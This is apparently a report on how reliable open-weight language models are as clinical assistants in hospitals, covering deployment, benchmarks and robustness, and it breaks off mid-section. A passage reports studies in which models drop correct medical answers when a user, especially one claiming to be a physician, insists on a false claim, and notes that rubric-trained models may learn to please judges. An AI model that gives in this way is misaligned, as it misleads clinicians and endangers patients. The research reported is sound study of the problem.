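# Reliability of open-source language models as assistants to physicians, and the evidence needed before deployment

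## What open-weight models are and how hospitals use them

An open-weight language model is a text-generating program whose trained parameters anyone can download and run under its licence. Hospitals install these models on their own computers and use them to search and summarise patient records, draft letters, check prescriptions and suggest diagnoses. In this report, "physician assistant" means software that assists a physician, not the health profession.

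A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest models have more than a trillion of them. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters until it predicts a very large body of text well, then train it further on examples of instructions and good answers. This procedure does not include looking up facts, so the output can include a realistic reference to a journal article that does not exist.

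### What the developer releases

Users of a proprietary model, such as the models behind ChatGPT, send text to the owner's service and receive text back, while the owner keeps the parameters private. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, the code needed to run them and a licence, but usually not the training data or the code used to prepare it.

These models are often loosely called "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more in version 1.0 of its AI definition. A developer must release not only the parameters but also the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that standard and found that none included the data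 recipe. A few models do meet the standard. The OSPO Alliance (2025) lists OLMo as one of them, and Llama and Mixtral among those that do not comply.

The missing training data matter to a hospital mainly because they limit what it can check. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first fully open pipeline for training medical models. They compared their 600,361 training examples with the public test sets and removed 4,197 that overlapped. A hospital that has only a model's weights cannot repeat that check, so it cannot tell whether a high exam score reflects medical knowledge or test questions that were in the training data. It also cannot search the data for deliberately planted errors. Fully open models still perform worse, however. The best of them averaged 54.6% on five medical benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with agreed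 answers), compared with 63.8% for Google's open-weight MedGemma-27B.

### Why hospitals run their own models, and what they take on

Hospitals usually choose open-weight models for confidentiality. Under local deployment, the model runs on computers the hospital controls, and patient data stay inside the hospital. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at University Hospital Bonn, where the responsible officers approved its use with records that still include patients' names.

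A downloaded model also stays the same. The owner of a proprietary service can alter or withdraw a model, and earlier test results then describe a model that is no longer available. A hospital with its own copy can keep using one exact model and configuration until it decides to change, which is called version pinning. Researchers have been careless about reporting versions. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 medical papers on language models and found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model specified its version.

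Hospitals also use open-weight models because of their cost and adaptability. In a letter from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*, Chang, Xu and Wei (2025) point to DeepSeek's permissive licence, modest computing needs and the freedom to train it further on local cases. More than 300 Chinese hospitals had installed DeepSeek by March 2025.

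Open-weight models are free to download, but hospitals have to pay for the hardware to run them. Bonn runs its model on a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs), each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Magdeburg's university hospital, according to *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (2026), uses a single newer GPU in a server that draws roughly 0.9 kilowatts when idle and 1.5 in use. Lausanne University Hospital had three older GPUs with 72 gigabytes in total, so *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) tested only models with up to 24 billion parameters there.

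The hospital also becomes responsible for security. Nowak and colleagues warn that a local model can still leak data through a software flaw, a wrong setting or a compromised component, and that stored conversations create a new set of sensitive records. Their system blocks outgoing connections and shuts down if a forbidden network route opens. Five hospital bodies, including the board and the works council, had to approve it. Their conditions included deleting chats within 30 days and requiring staff to take a course before they could log in.

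Maintenance and testing continue for as long as the system is in use. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 software developers, most of whom presumably work outside health care, 24% named maintenance as a difficulty with open models and 18% named evaluation. Hospitals also have to do clinical testing. Yesil (2026) notes in *Ant Group Open-Sources Afu Medical Models* that publishing weights does not satisfy the regulatory requirements for clinical use, and a hospital that builds a tool may take on legal duties of its own.

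### Fine-tuning, quantisation and retrieval

Hospitals seldom use a model unmodified. One way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which continues its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples and so changes its parameters. This can greatly improve performance on a narrow task. At Lausanne, a small, older language model fine-tuned on 3,010 of the hospital's own documents scored 0.94 out of 1 at finding names, dates and other identifying details, while the best of six newer downloaded models scored 0.34 without such training. Fine-tuning can also worsen performance on other tasks. Four of the six models that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points on a test of following explicit instructions.

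Quantisation stores each parameter at lower precision to save memory. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each and about 336 gigabytes at four bits. Bonn's eight GPUs hold 640 gigabytes, so the team there had to quantise the model. Rounding the parameters can change the model's answers, so a hospital should test the quantised version itself rather than rely on published results for the full-precision one.

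Retrieval gives a model new information without changing its parameters. A search program fetches guidelines, papers or entries from the record and passes them to the model with the question, so that the answer can cite them. The hospital can update a guideline without retraining the model, and the physician can check the cited sources. Chang and colleagues regard this tracing of sources as essential for avoiding catastrophic mistakes. Of the 34 Magdeburg users who criticised the quality of answers, 12 complained of false content such as invented references. Answers based on retrieval can still be wrong, since the search may miss the relevant passage or the model may misstate it.

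### The tasks, and who can catch an error

The table is ordered roughly from clerical work to decision support, meaning output intended to inform a clinician's choice of diagnosis, test or treatment. The errors listed are illustrative.

| Task | What an error looks like | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information in a record | The answer misses an allergy noted years ago | Only someone who reads the record; the answer shows no gap |
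| Summarising | A suspected diagnosis appears as a confirmed one | A physician who knows the patient, but hardly the next one, who has only the summary |
| Drafting notes and letters | The note describes an examination that nobody performed | The clinician who signs it, if that clinician reads it closely |
| Extracting data and codes | A registry entry lists the wrong side effect | A coder who goes back to the text; software can reject codes that do not exist |
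| Checking prescriptions | No warning appears for a dangerous combination | The pharmacist, or the nurse who gives the drug |
| Suggesting diagnoses | The list leaves out the one urgent condition | A physician who had already thought of it; otherwise later tests or the patient's decline |
| Suggesting treatments | The dose ignores poor kidney function | The prescriber or pharmacist, before the first dose |

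The order is only approximate, because a missed allergy can be as deadly as a bad treatment suggestion. The ease of checking the output changes more steadily down the table. A translated report can be checked against its original, but checking a suggested diagnosis means doing the clinical reasoning again.

The Bonn pilot fits this pattern. For one week in July 2025, 22 radiologists could use ten prepared prompts in their daily work. Afterwards they reported any critical errors, defined as false statements, omissions or inventions that could harm a patient if uncorrected. Nobody reported one in translation, language correction or four other tasks. Of the 16 who had the model draft conclusions from imaging findings, three reported at least one critical error, and two of those reported several. These numbers are small and include only the errors that busy radiologists noticed and remembered.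 Participants also said that verifying the suggested diagnostic codes saved little time over looking the codes up by hand, which shows that checking can use up the benefit.

A system's intended use states the task, users and patients for which it is offered. Bonn had fixed this in advance as text support in radiology, with no autonomous decisions. Such a limit is harder to maintain on a general chat platform. At Magdeburg, where staff could ask the model anything, health care professionals used it for high-stakes work more than any other group did, mainly for decision support.

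### What reliability consists of

A single score cannot describe a tool with so many uses. Accuracy is the share of answers that agree with a reference standard, which is the judgement or later finding treated as correct. Omissions need a separate count because a summary can contain only true statements and still leave out an important one. Invented content, which researchers often call hallucination, also needs its own count. When clinicians at Lausanne checked 20 discharge letters translated by each of six models, they found invented content in 11 of the 20 translations from one medically fine-tuned model and in none from Mistral Small, a general-purpose model.

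Consistency is agreement between repeated runs. The software often draws the next token at random according to the computed probabilities, so the same question can produce different advice on different runs. A hospital can set the software to take the most probable token every time, as the Lausanne researchers did. This removes most of the variation but does not correct wrong answers.

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A physician who has to decide which outputs to double-check needs calibration more than a slightly higher average score.

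The rate of harmful advice comes closest to what patients care about, but it is difficult to measure. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues measured how well clinicians agreed on which of two answers was safer. Agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A harm rate therefore depends heavily on who judges the answers, and a study that relied on one reviewer deserves some suspicion.

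Yes-or-no tasks allow more exact measures. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 prescriptions, 20 of which contain a dangerous interaction. It flags 18 of those 20, along with 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

- Sensitivity, the share of real problems that the tool flags, is 18/20, or 90%.
- Specificity, the share of harmless prescriptions that it leaves alone, is 931/980, or 95%.
- Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, is 18/67, or 27%.

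Nearly three alerts in four are false, even though sensitivity and specificity look excellent, because dangerous interactions are rare in this example. If 200 of the 1,000 prescriptions contained one, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 180 true alerts and 40 false ones, for a predictive value of 82%. A predictive value measured on a test set with many dangerous interactions will therefore overstate the tool's predictive value on an ordinary ward. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because the tool scores 94.9% and a program that never flagged anything would score 98%. Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", and often report their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 0.41 here.

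### The models in use in late 2026

General-purpose models dominate medical research. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that models built for biomedicine never exceeded 2.6% of all model mentions in a quarter from 2023 to mid-2026. The open-weight families that recur in medical studies include Meta's Llama (version 3.3, December 2024), DeepSeek (V3, December 2024), Google's Gemma (Gemma 3, March 2025) and Alibaba's Qwen (Qwen3, April 2025). *HealMed* (2026) lists these release dates. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer, followed V3 in January 2025. France's Mistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss also appear in medical studies.

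Developers release new general models every few weeks. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) describes it as the largest open model in the world. Politics can narrow the choice of models. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) report that a US order restricts DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement but leaves unclear how it affects models derived from DeepSeek.

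The medical models ChatDoctor and MedAlpaca date from 2023 and are now of historical interest. Meditron, from the Swiss university EPFL, also began in 2023 and has gone through several versions, up to a fully open one in May 2026. HuatuoGPT-o1 came out in December 2024. Google released the 27-billion-parameter text version of MedGemma in May 2025, version 1.5 in January 2026 and MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026. According to *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026), the new model can query patient records and call other software, and comes in one size for hospital servers and another for laptops and phones. Ant Group open-sourced its own family of medical models on 23 November 2026. *蚂蚁百灵医疗健康大模型宣布开源* (IT之家, 2026) gives the sizes as 124 billion parameters for individual doctors and 562 billion for institutions.

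Clinical research has not kept up with this pace. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculate that by mid-2026 the newest model named in a medical study was on average about eighteen months old when the study appeared, up from four months in early 2023. When a hospital chooses a model in December 2026, most of the published evidence will be about earlier models.

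## Tests on exam questions and published cases

The simplest way to test a medical language model is to give it questions with known answers. The most widely used set, MedQA, draws on the US medical licensing exam. Each of its 1,273 test questions describes a patient and offers four options, and a program compares the model's chosen letter with the answer key. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) puts the human passing score at 60% and the expert score at 87%.

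Open-ended tests give no answer options, so the model has to name the diagnosis or treatment itself. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so each response has to be checked against the reference answer. In large tests, a second language model, known as the judge, usually does this. Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, and an independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts, though comparing an answer with a key is a fairly easy task.

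Many clinical requests have no single correct answer. For these, physicians write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain and errors it should avoid, each with a weight. The judge marks every item as met or not met. The score is the total weight of the items met, with errors counting as negative, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

Suppose a nurse describes a patient with a suspected stroke. The rubric gives 7 points for recommending an immediate brain scan, 5 for asking when the symptoms began and 3 for checking blood sugar. It deducts 6 for advising aspirin before the scan has ruled out bleeding. An answer that recommends the scan, the blood sugar check and the aspirin scores (7 + 3 − 6)/15, or 27%. An answer that earns all 15 points but also advises aspirin still scores 60%, even though that advice might kill the patient.

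OpenAI's HealthBench applies this method to 5,000 conversations, using 48,562 rubric items written by 262 physicians, according to the abstract on LLM Stats' *HealthBench Hard* page. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that are difficult even for leading models. A successor, *HealthBench Professional*, covers clinicians' use of ChatGPT at work for advice on care, writing and documentation, and medical research. In about a third of its 525 conversations, physicians deliberately tried to provoke a bad answer.

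Longer answers tend to meet more rubric items, as the Korean company NAVER notes in its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). Scores also depend on how strict the judge is, so it is safest to compare models only within one study. *MedPsy* (2026) reports HealthBench results for five models under three different judges, and the scores changed with the judge's strictness but the order of the models did not. A score of 100 is not a realistic target. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists answers written by physicians at 43.7, below the 48.1 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 was also the judge.

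### The gap between open-weight and proprietary models

The gap between open-weight and proprietary models has almost closed on medical licensing questions. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested models on the MedQA question set in October 2026 for *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. OpenAI's proprietary GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.9% correctly and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 95.5%, a difference of 17 questions. Qwen3.8-27B reached 95.4%. Its parameters take up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it would fit on one of Bonn's eight GPUs.

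Differences of a few points between studies mean little. Llama 4 Maverick scored 83.8% in that test and 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's, on the same 1,273 questions. The two teams used different prompts and hosting services, which changed the score by 6.1 points, more than four times the gap between the best open-weight model and the best proprietary one.

The gap is wider on harder tests. In November 2026, NAVER published scores for general-purpose models on six tests, all run under the same procedure. The figures below are for models in "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering.

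| Test | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing questions) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 96.5 | GLM-5.2, 95.2 | 1.3 |
| NEJM AI QA (Israeli specialist exams) | Claude Opus 5, 85.1 | GLM-5.2, 81.6 | 3.5 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge (published cases with options) | Claude Opus 5, 88.9 | GLM-5.2, 83.0 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | Claude Opus 5, 42.3 | Qwen3.8-27B, 35.6 | 6.6 |
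| MedXpertQA (difficult exam questions) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71.3 | Gemma 4 31B, 58.6 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5, 69.2 | Qwen3.5-397B, 52.9 | 16.3 |

The last row is the most relevant to a hospital that wants a model to advise its physicians, because its questions resemble those clinicians ask at work. The best proprietary model leads there by 16 points. However, the proprietary model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23.1 on HealthBench Hard, below all six general-purpose open-weight models that NAVER tested in this mode.

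The gap on HealthBench Professional grows to 23.5 points when the models answer without reasoning first. Claude Opus 5 loses just over a point, while Qwen3.5-397B loses more than eight. This matters to hospitals with modest hardware, because reasoning takes time and a physician in a clinic may not wait for it. In the test by Freyer and colleagues, reasoning raised the open-weight Kimi K2.5's MedQA score from 85.0% to 94.5%, but it also raised the median time per question from under two seconds to 44 seconds.

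Size is a poor guide to performance among open-weight models. Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 51.8 on HealthBench Professional, about a point below Qwen3.5-397B, which has thirteen times as many parameters. The choice of model matters even more among the smallest ones. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% on MedQA, while Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of similar size, scored 67.5%.

Developers of both open-source and proprietary models have released newer ones since NAVER chose its candidates, so these gaps reflect models from a few months ago. An independent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, suggests that proprietary models still lead. The index combines medical knowledge with other abilities, such as reading long records and using software, and configurations of Anthropic's Claude hold the top three places.

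The ranking of models can reverse when the test is in a different language. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models*, gave several models the 2021 Chinese licensing exam. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96%, while three OpenAI models scored 75% to 76%. When the team translated the questions into English, GPT-4o's score rose from 75.3% to 83.5%. These models are now out of date, but the result is a reason not to rely on English scores in a hospital that works in another language.

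### Medical models and medical tools

Models with extra medical training do not consistently score higher than general-purpose models, partly because training for one kind of test can harm performance on another. NAVER's report cites an experiment in which training with rubrics raised Qwen3-32B's score on HealthBench Hard from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its accuracy on MedXpertQA from 22.4% to 17.6%. Shanzhi-M1, a medical model, scored 44.7 on HealthBench Hard by its developer's account, while the general-purpose Gemma 4 31B scored 23.8. On MedXpertQA, Shanzhi-M1 scored 19.3% and Gemma scored 58.6%.

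NAVER's own model, KMed-31B, is a version of Gemma 4 31B trained further, partly on simulated consultations that a judge scored with rubrics. In thinking mode, its HealthBench Hard score rose from 23.8 to 51.5, higher than any proprietary model in the comparison, and its HealthBench Professional score rose from 42.0 to 59.2. Its scores on the four multiple-choice tests barely changed. The training may have taught the model to ask for missing information and give fuller answers, which would be useful on a ward, but it may also have taught the model to write the kind of answer that judges like. These scores do not distinguish between the two effects, and the main comparison does not correct for answer length.

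*MedPsy* gives more reason for suspicion. It reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters beat the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma on HealthBench under all three judges, and a model one-sixteenth the size is unlikely to know more medicine.

There is a similar dispute about commercial tools. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general proprietary models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two assistants made for clinicians. The version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 used newer general models. Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing questions, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On open-ended conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical tools 62.6% and 61.3%. The general models also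 scored higher on a third set, of real queries from physicians.

Critics objected that the researchers typed questions into the clinical tools in a browser but reached the general models through programming interfaces, which can affect the length and style of answers. OpenEvidence has called for a retraction, alleging methodological flaws and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The objection about access seems fair, especially for the rubric scores, where length counts, but it explains less of the eight-point difference on multiple-choice questions. The study included no open-weight model, so it offers hospitals choosing one only the general caution that they shouldn't accept a medical label in place of test results.

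### Familiar questions and visible answers

MedQA's questions and answers are available online, so a model may have been trained on them, which researchers call contamination. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this by giving twelve models only the answer options for each question and asking them to reconstruct the question. The success rate ranged from 9.3% for the weakest model to 26.8% for the strongest. The models may have recalled some questions and inferred others, since answer options such as four unusual drug names can reveal a lot about the question.

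The models scored 7.4 points higher, on average, on questions they could reconstruct, but most of their correct answers were to questions they could not. Depending on the model, 56% to 71% of all questions were answered correctly but not reconstructed, and 7% to 25% were both answered correctly and reconstructed. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity does not account for most of the score. This is reasonable but not certain, because a model might have learned which answer belongs to a question without being able to reproduce the question. Ruling this out would require searching the training data, which hospitals seldom have.

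Removing the answer options had a much larger effect. Average accuracy over three question sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two MedGemma models, the only ones in the group with special medical training, dropped the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points.

Part of this 31-point drop is probably due to the questions, because some make little sense without their options, such as those that ask for the exception or the least likely cause. NAVER screened out such items when it converted MedQA questions to an open format for training, but Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all 2,576 questions. The drop therefore probably overstates how much the models depend on recognising the right answer.

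Comparisons between models are safer, because every model faced the same defective questions. When the answer options were visible, each developer's larger model scored an average of 10.1 points higher than its smaller one. Without the options, the average gap was 13.4 points, and it widened for all six developers. Multiple-choice tests therefore understate the gap between small and large models, which matters because many hospitals can afford to run only small ones.

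### Cases published after the models' training

A more direct way to rule out memorization is to use cases published after the models were trained. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They compared five models on multiple-choice questions from public sources and on open-ended questions based on case reports that first became public in 2025 or later, after every model's training cutoff. They searched for early online versions and preprints, and dropped 96 of 1,372 candidate reports as a result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each report as a short case without the diagnosis, and later acted as the judge.

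Each model answered once without retrieved text and once with it. The search program retrieved this text from guidelines and a textbook for the exam questions, and from older case reports for the new cases.

| Model | Gain from retrieval on exam questions, in points | New cases, model alone | New cases, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (proprietary) | 0.3 | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.8 | 55.1% | 65.0% |
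| Llama 4 Scout | 1.4 | 51.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.9 | 46.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 8.6 | 37.5% | 60.2% |

Without retrieval, GPT-5 scored 92.7% on the exam questions and Gemma 3 scored 76.9%. GPT-5's score fell to 77.1% on the new cases. Chanda and colleagues warn that this drop does not measure how much of its exam score came from memory, because only one of the two sets offers answer options. The gap between the models within each set is a better guide. GPT-5 led Gemma 3 by 15.8 percentage points on the exam questions and by 39.6 on the new cases.

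Gemma 3 made roughly three times as many errors as GPT-5 in both sets, with error rates of 23.1% against 7.3% on the exam questions and 62.5% against 22.9% on the new cases. Harder questions spread scores out, so the wider percentage-point gap on the new cases does not prove that Gemma 3 had memorised the exam. A hospital that looked only at exam scores would expect Gemma 3 to give about 16 more wrong answers per hundred questions than GPT-5, but on unfamiliar cases it might give about 40 more.

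Retrieval helped the weak models most. It halved the gap between GPT-5 and Gemma 3 on the new cases, to 20.3 points, and brought the four open-weight models within five points of each other. A hospital with limited hardware may gain more from a good medical library than from a slightly better model. How much more is unclear, because the researchers counted only the questions for which the search program rated the material it found as sufficient (437 of the 998 new questions and 2,207 of the 4,855 exam questions). The results don't show how retrieval performs on the rest, where a poor passage could do harm. All five models are also at least a generation old, although the researchers later tested Llama 4 Scout with 46 physicians in the same study.

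### Early and late diagnosis

Published cases can also show where in the diagnostic process a model fails, but the results depend heavily on which cases the researchers choose. *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* (Chan, Xu and Lv, 2025) used 100 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published as teaching puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35% of them, compared with 39% for GPT-4 in an earlier study of 70 such cases. DeepSeek-R1's differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings, included the correct one in 48% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-4, even though DeepSeek-R1's lists were longer (about twelve entries against nine).

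The comparison is of historical interest because both models are long out of date. It was also imprecise, since each model was tested on its own set of cases. Chan and colleagues argue that DeepSeek-R1 could not have seen the answers because its training data reportedly exclude subscription journals. Outsiders cannot check what the training data contain, and the model could have seen summaries of famous cases published outside the journal.

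Results on textbook cases are very different. *Systematic evaluation of the DeepSeek large language model for clinical diagnostic reasoning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the February 2025 version of DeepSeek on 29 cases from the Merck Manual, a standard medical reference. Three people separately entered each case and asked for a differential diagnosis, tests, a final diagnosis and a treatment plan, in that order. The model scored 97.7% on the final diagnosis but 73.0% on the differential.

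The pattern suggests that the model was better at recognising a disease from a full set of findings than at deciding, early on, which diseases to consider. When a two-year-old had inhaled an object, the model placed it in the right lung, where such objects most often lodge, and overlooked the wheezing on the left. It relied on general statistics over the patient's own signs. When a man had overdosed on a beta blocker, it repeatedly identified the drug as a calcium channel blocker.

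The two percentages warrant caution. A final diagnosis is usually one item, but a differential diagnosis lists several, so a model that omits one of four loses a quarter of the marks. The final-diagnosis score covers only 27 cases because two others had no defined diagnosis. One person did all the scoring, the researchers supplied image findings as text, and the cases are public.

However, Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a larger simulation. *ClinicalMC* turned thousands of records and case reports into simulated hospital stays, in which one model plays the doctor and others supply the patient's complaints and test results. On the English cases, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 27.7% on the preliminary diagnosis and 69.6% on the final one, while the proprietary GPT-5-mini scored 31.9% and 58.5%. Averaged over all tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 was barely behind GPT-5-mini,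 at 44.7% to 46.9%, but physicians averaged 87.5%. Scoring is harsh on some tasks, since a treatment plan earns points only where it overlaps with what the original doctors did, and another plan may have been just as good.

Together, these studies suggest that the models are weakest at the start of a case, when a physician might most want a second opinion.

### What hospitals can learn from a benchmark

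The writer of an exam question has already done much of the clinical work by picking out the relevant facts, putting them in order and making sure that they point to one answer. A real patient record contains irrelevant and contradictory entries, and it may lack a necessary fact because nobody has asked the patient about it. Freyer and colleagues point out that the available information may also be insufficient for a decision, in which case the right answer is to order another test or wait. Published case reports are also atypical, because journals choose them for being instructive. Researchers have tried to bring tests closer to clinical practice by altering exam questions and by using real hospital records.

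Benchmarks also do not measure whether a busy physician would notice a model's wrong answers, how long checking them would take, or whether physicians would use the program. A model that makes few but persuasive mistakes could do more harm than one with a lower score and obvious mistakes.

These tests are still worth running, partly because they cost little. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on 3,076 questions for about $61 in fees. A full run of MedQA on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs about 24 cents at the prices Freyer and colleagues recorded. A hospital can therefore test the exact version it plans to install, after quantisation and with its own settings, and repeat the test after every change. A sudden drop in the score would reveal a faulty installation before any patient was involved.

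A benchmark can also show how far to trust a model's stated confidence. Freyer and colleagues tested decision models, a newer type of program that returns one of the permitted options with a probability instead of writing text. Of the answers with a stated probability of at least 90%, 3.0% were wrong for Decider V1.1 27B and 11.5% for Drex v1.5, both open-weight models. If a hospital accepted such answers without review, an answer from Drex would be nearly four times as likely to be wrong as one from Decider.

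A low score is more informative than a high one. If a model cannot pick the right answer from four options when the case is tidy and the question may have been in its training data, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a ward. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% on MedQA, which is low enough to rule it out for diagnostic advice without a costly clinical study. This reasoning holds only for tasks that require medical knowledge. Lausanne's small fine-tuned model only had to find identifying details in documents, so an exam score would have been the wrong reason to reject it.

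## How the models respond to poor input and to modification

Exam questions are accurate and complete, while the questions that physicians type into a hospital's system often contain mistakes and gaps. To study the effect, researchers add a false claim, delete part of the history or reword an instruction, changing one thing at a time, and compare the answers. These experiments can show that a failure exists and what triggers it, but not how often it happens on a ward, because the researchers decide how many questions to alter.

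### Giving in to the user

A model may answer a question correctly and then drop the answer when the user objects. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) measured it in five open-weight models, using 500 questions with verified answers from MedQuAD, a collection of consumer health information from US National Institutes of Health websites. Another model wrote a plausible false claim to contradict each answer, and a physician checked the claims.

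In the single-turn trials, the user's first message contained the question and the false claim. The model counted as giving in if its answer was wrong and agreed with the claim. In the multi-turn trials, the model first answered the question on its own. If that answer was correct, the simulated user objected with the false claim, and the model counted as giving in if it switched its answer.

The researchers also varied who the user claimed to be, what evidence the user offered and whether the model's instructions contained the verified answer. This last condition, which they call grounding, imitates a retrieval system that always finds the right passage. The team ran each of the 48 combinations ten times per question and model, for 1.2 million trials in total.

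The models gave in to 2.53% of the single-turn claims and 6.99% of the multi-turn ones, with large differences between models.

| Model | Claim in the first message | Objection after a correct answer | Same, user claims to be a physician | Same, with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.81% | 0.41% | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.15% | 2.69% | 5.08% | 2.02% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4.37% | 8.64% | 8.53% | 8.20% |
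| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.84% | 9.45% | 10.56% | 9.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 4.50% | 14.12% | 20.81% | 11.96% |

The comparison between the first two columns probably understates the effect of an objection, because some single-turn errors must come from questions the model would have got wrong anyway, and the multi-turn trials exclude those. However, the pattern does not hold for gpt-oss-120b, and SycEval, an earlier study by Fanous and colleagues (2025) of three proprietary models on the same question collection, found the reverse.

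The models were more likely to give in when a user claimed to be a physician, which is a problem in a tool for physicians. In the multi-turn trials, they gave in to 9.01% of users who claimed to be physicians, 8.15% of those who claimed to be medical students, and 5.05% of laypeople.

Invented evidence had opposite effects in the two kinds of trial. Citing invented guidelines in the first message raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08%, but citing them in an objection lowered it from 8.69%, the rate for a bare contradiction, to 5.67%. Ping and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of two of the models and found that more of it went into assessing the user's claim and evidence when these came in a separate message. They suggest that this extra scrutiny explains the reversal, but caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, however, an objection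 citing a single invented article raised the rate from 7.91% to 12.55%.

Grounding cut the single-turn rate, where the question contains a false premise, from 3.73% to 1.34%, but it cut the multi-turn rate, where the user insists, only from 7.80% to 6.30%. Real retrieval will probably help less than grounding did, because it sometimes misses the relevant passage.

The rates varied even more between questions than between models. On questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk, the models gave in 16.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other topics. A hospital's rate would therefore depend on what its staff ask. The low rates for gpt-oss-120b deserve some caution because it judged all the answers, including its own, although its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human raters.

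### When one error is worse than another

A model that doesn't change its answers in response to false claims can still give dangerous advice if it treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose a patient with a sudden headache may have bleeding in the brain, and a scan would show whether they do. The physician can order the scan or send the patient home. Let *p* be the probability of bleeding, *M* the harm from missing it, and *S* the harm from an unnecessary scan, including the radiation and the delay for other patients.

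Sending the patient home has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Scanning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *S*. Scanning is the better choice when the first is larger than the second, which happens when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *M*).

If a missed bleed is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the threshold for scanning is a 1% chance of bleeding. Suppose 100 patients each have a 5% chance. Sending them all home misses five bleeds, which is as bad as 495 unnecessary scans (5 × 99). Scanning them all leads to only 95 unnecessary scans. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and the best policy would be to send everyone home. That policy is right for 95 of the 100 patients, so it would score well on a test that measures only accuracy.

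In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adjust their threshold when told how much worse one type of error is than the other. They used two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and a public dataset of 768 women, some of whom later developed diabetes. The models had to classify each woman's risk as high or low. The prompts stated how bad a missed case was relative to a false alarm, with ratios from 20:1 to 1:20 and in three different wordings.

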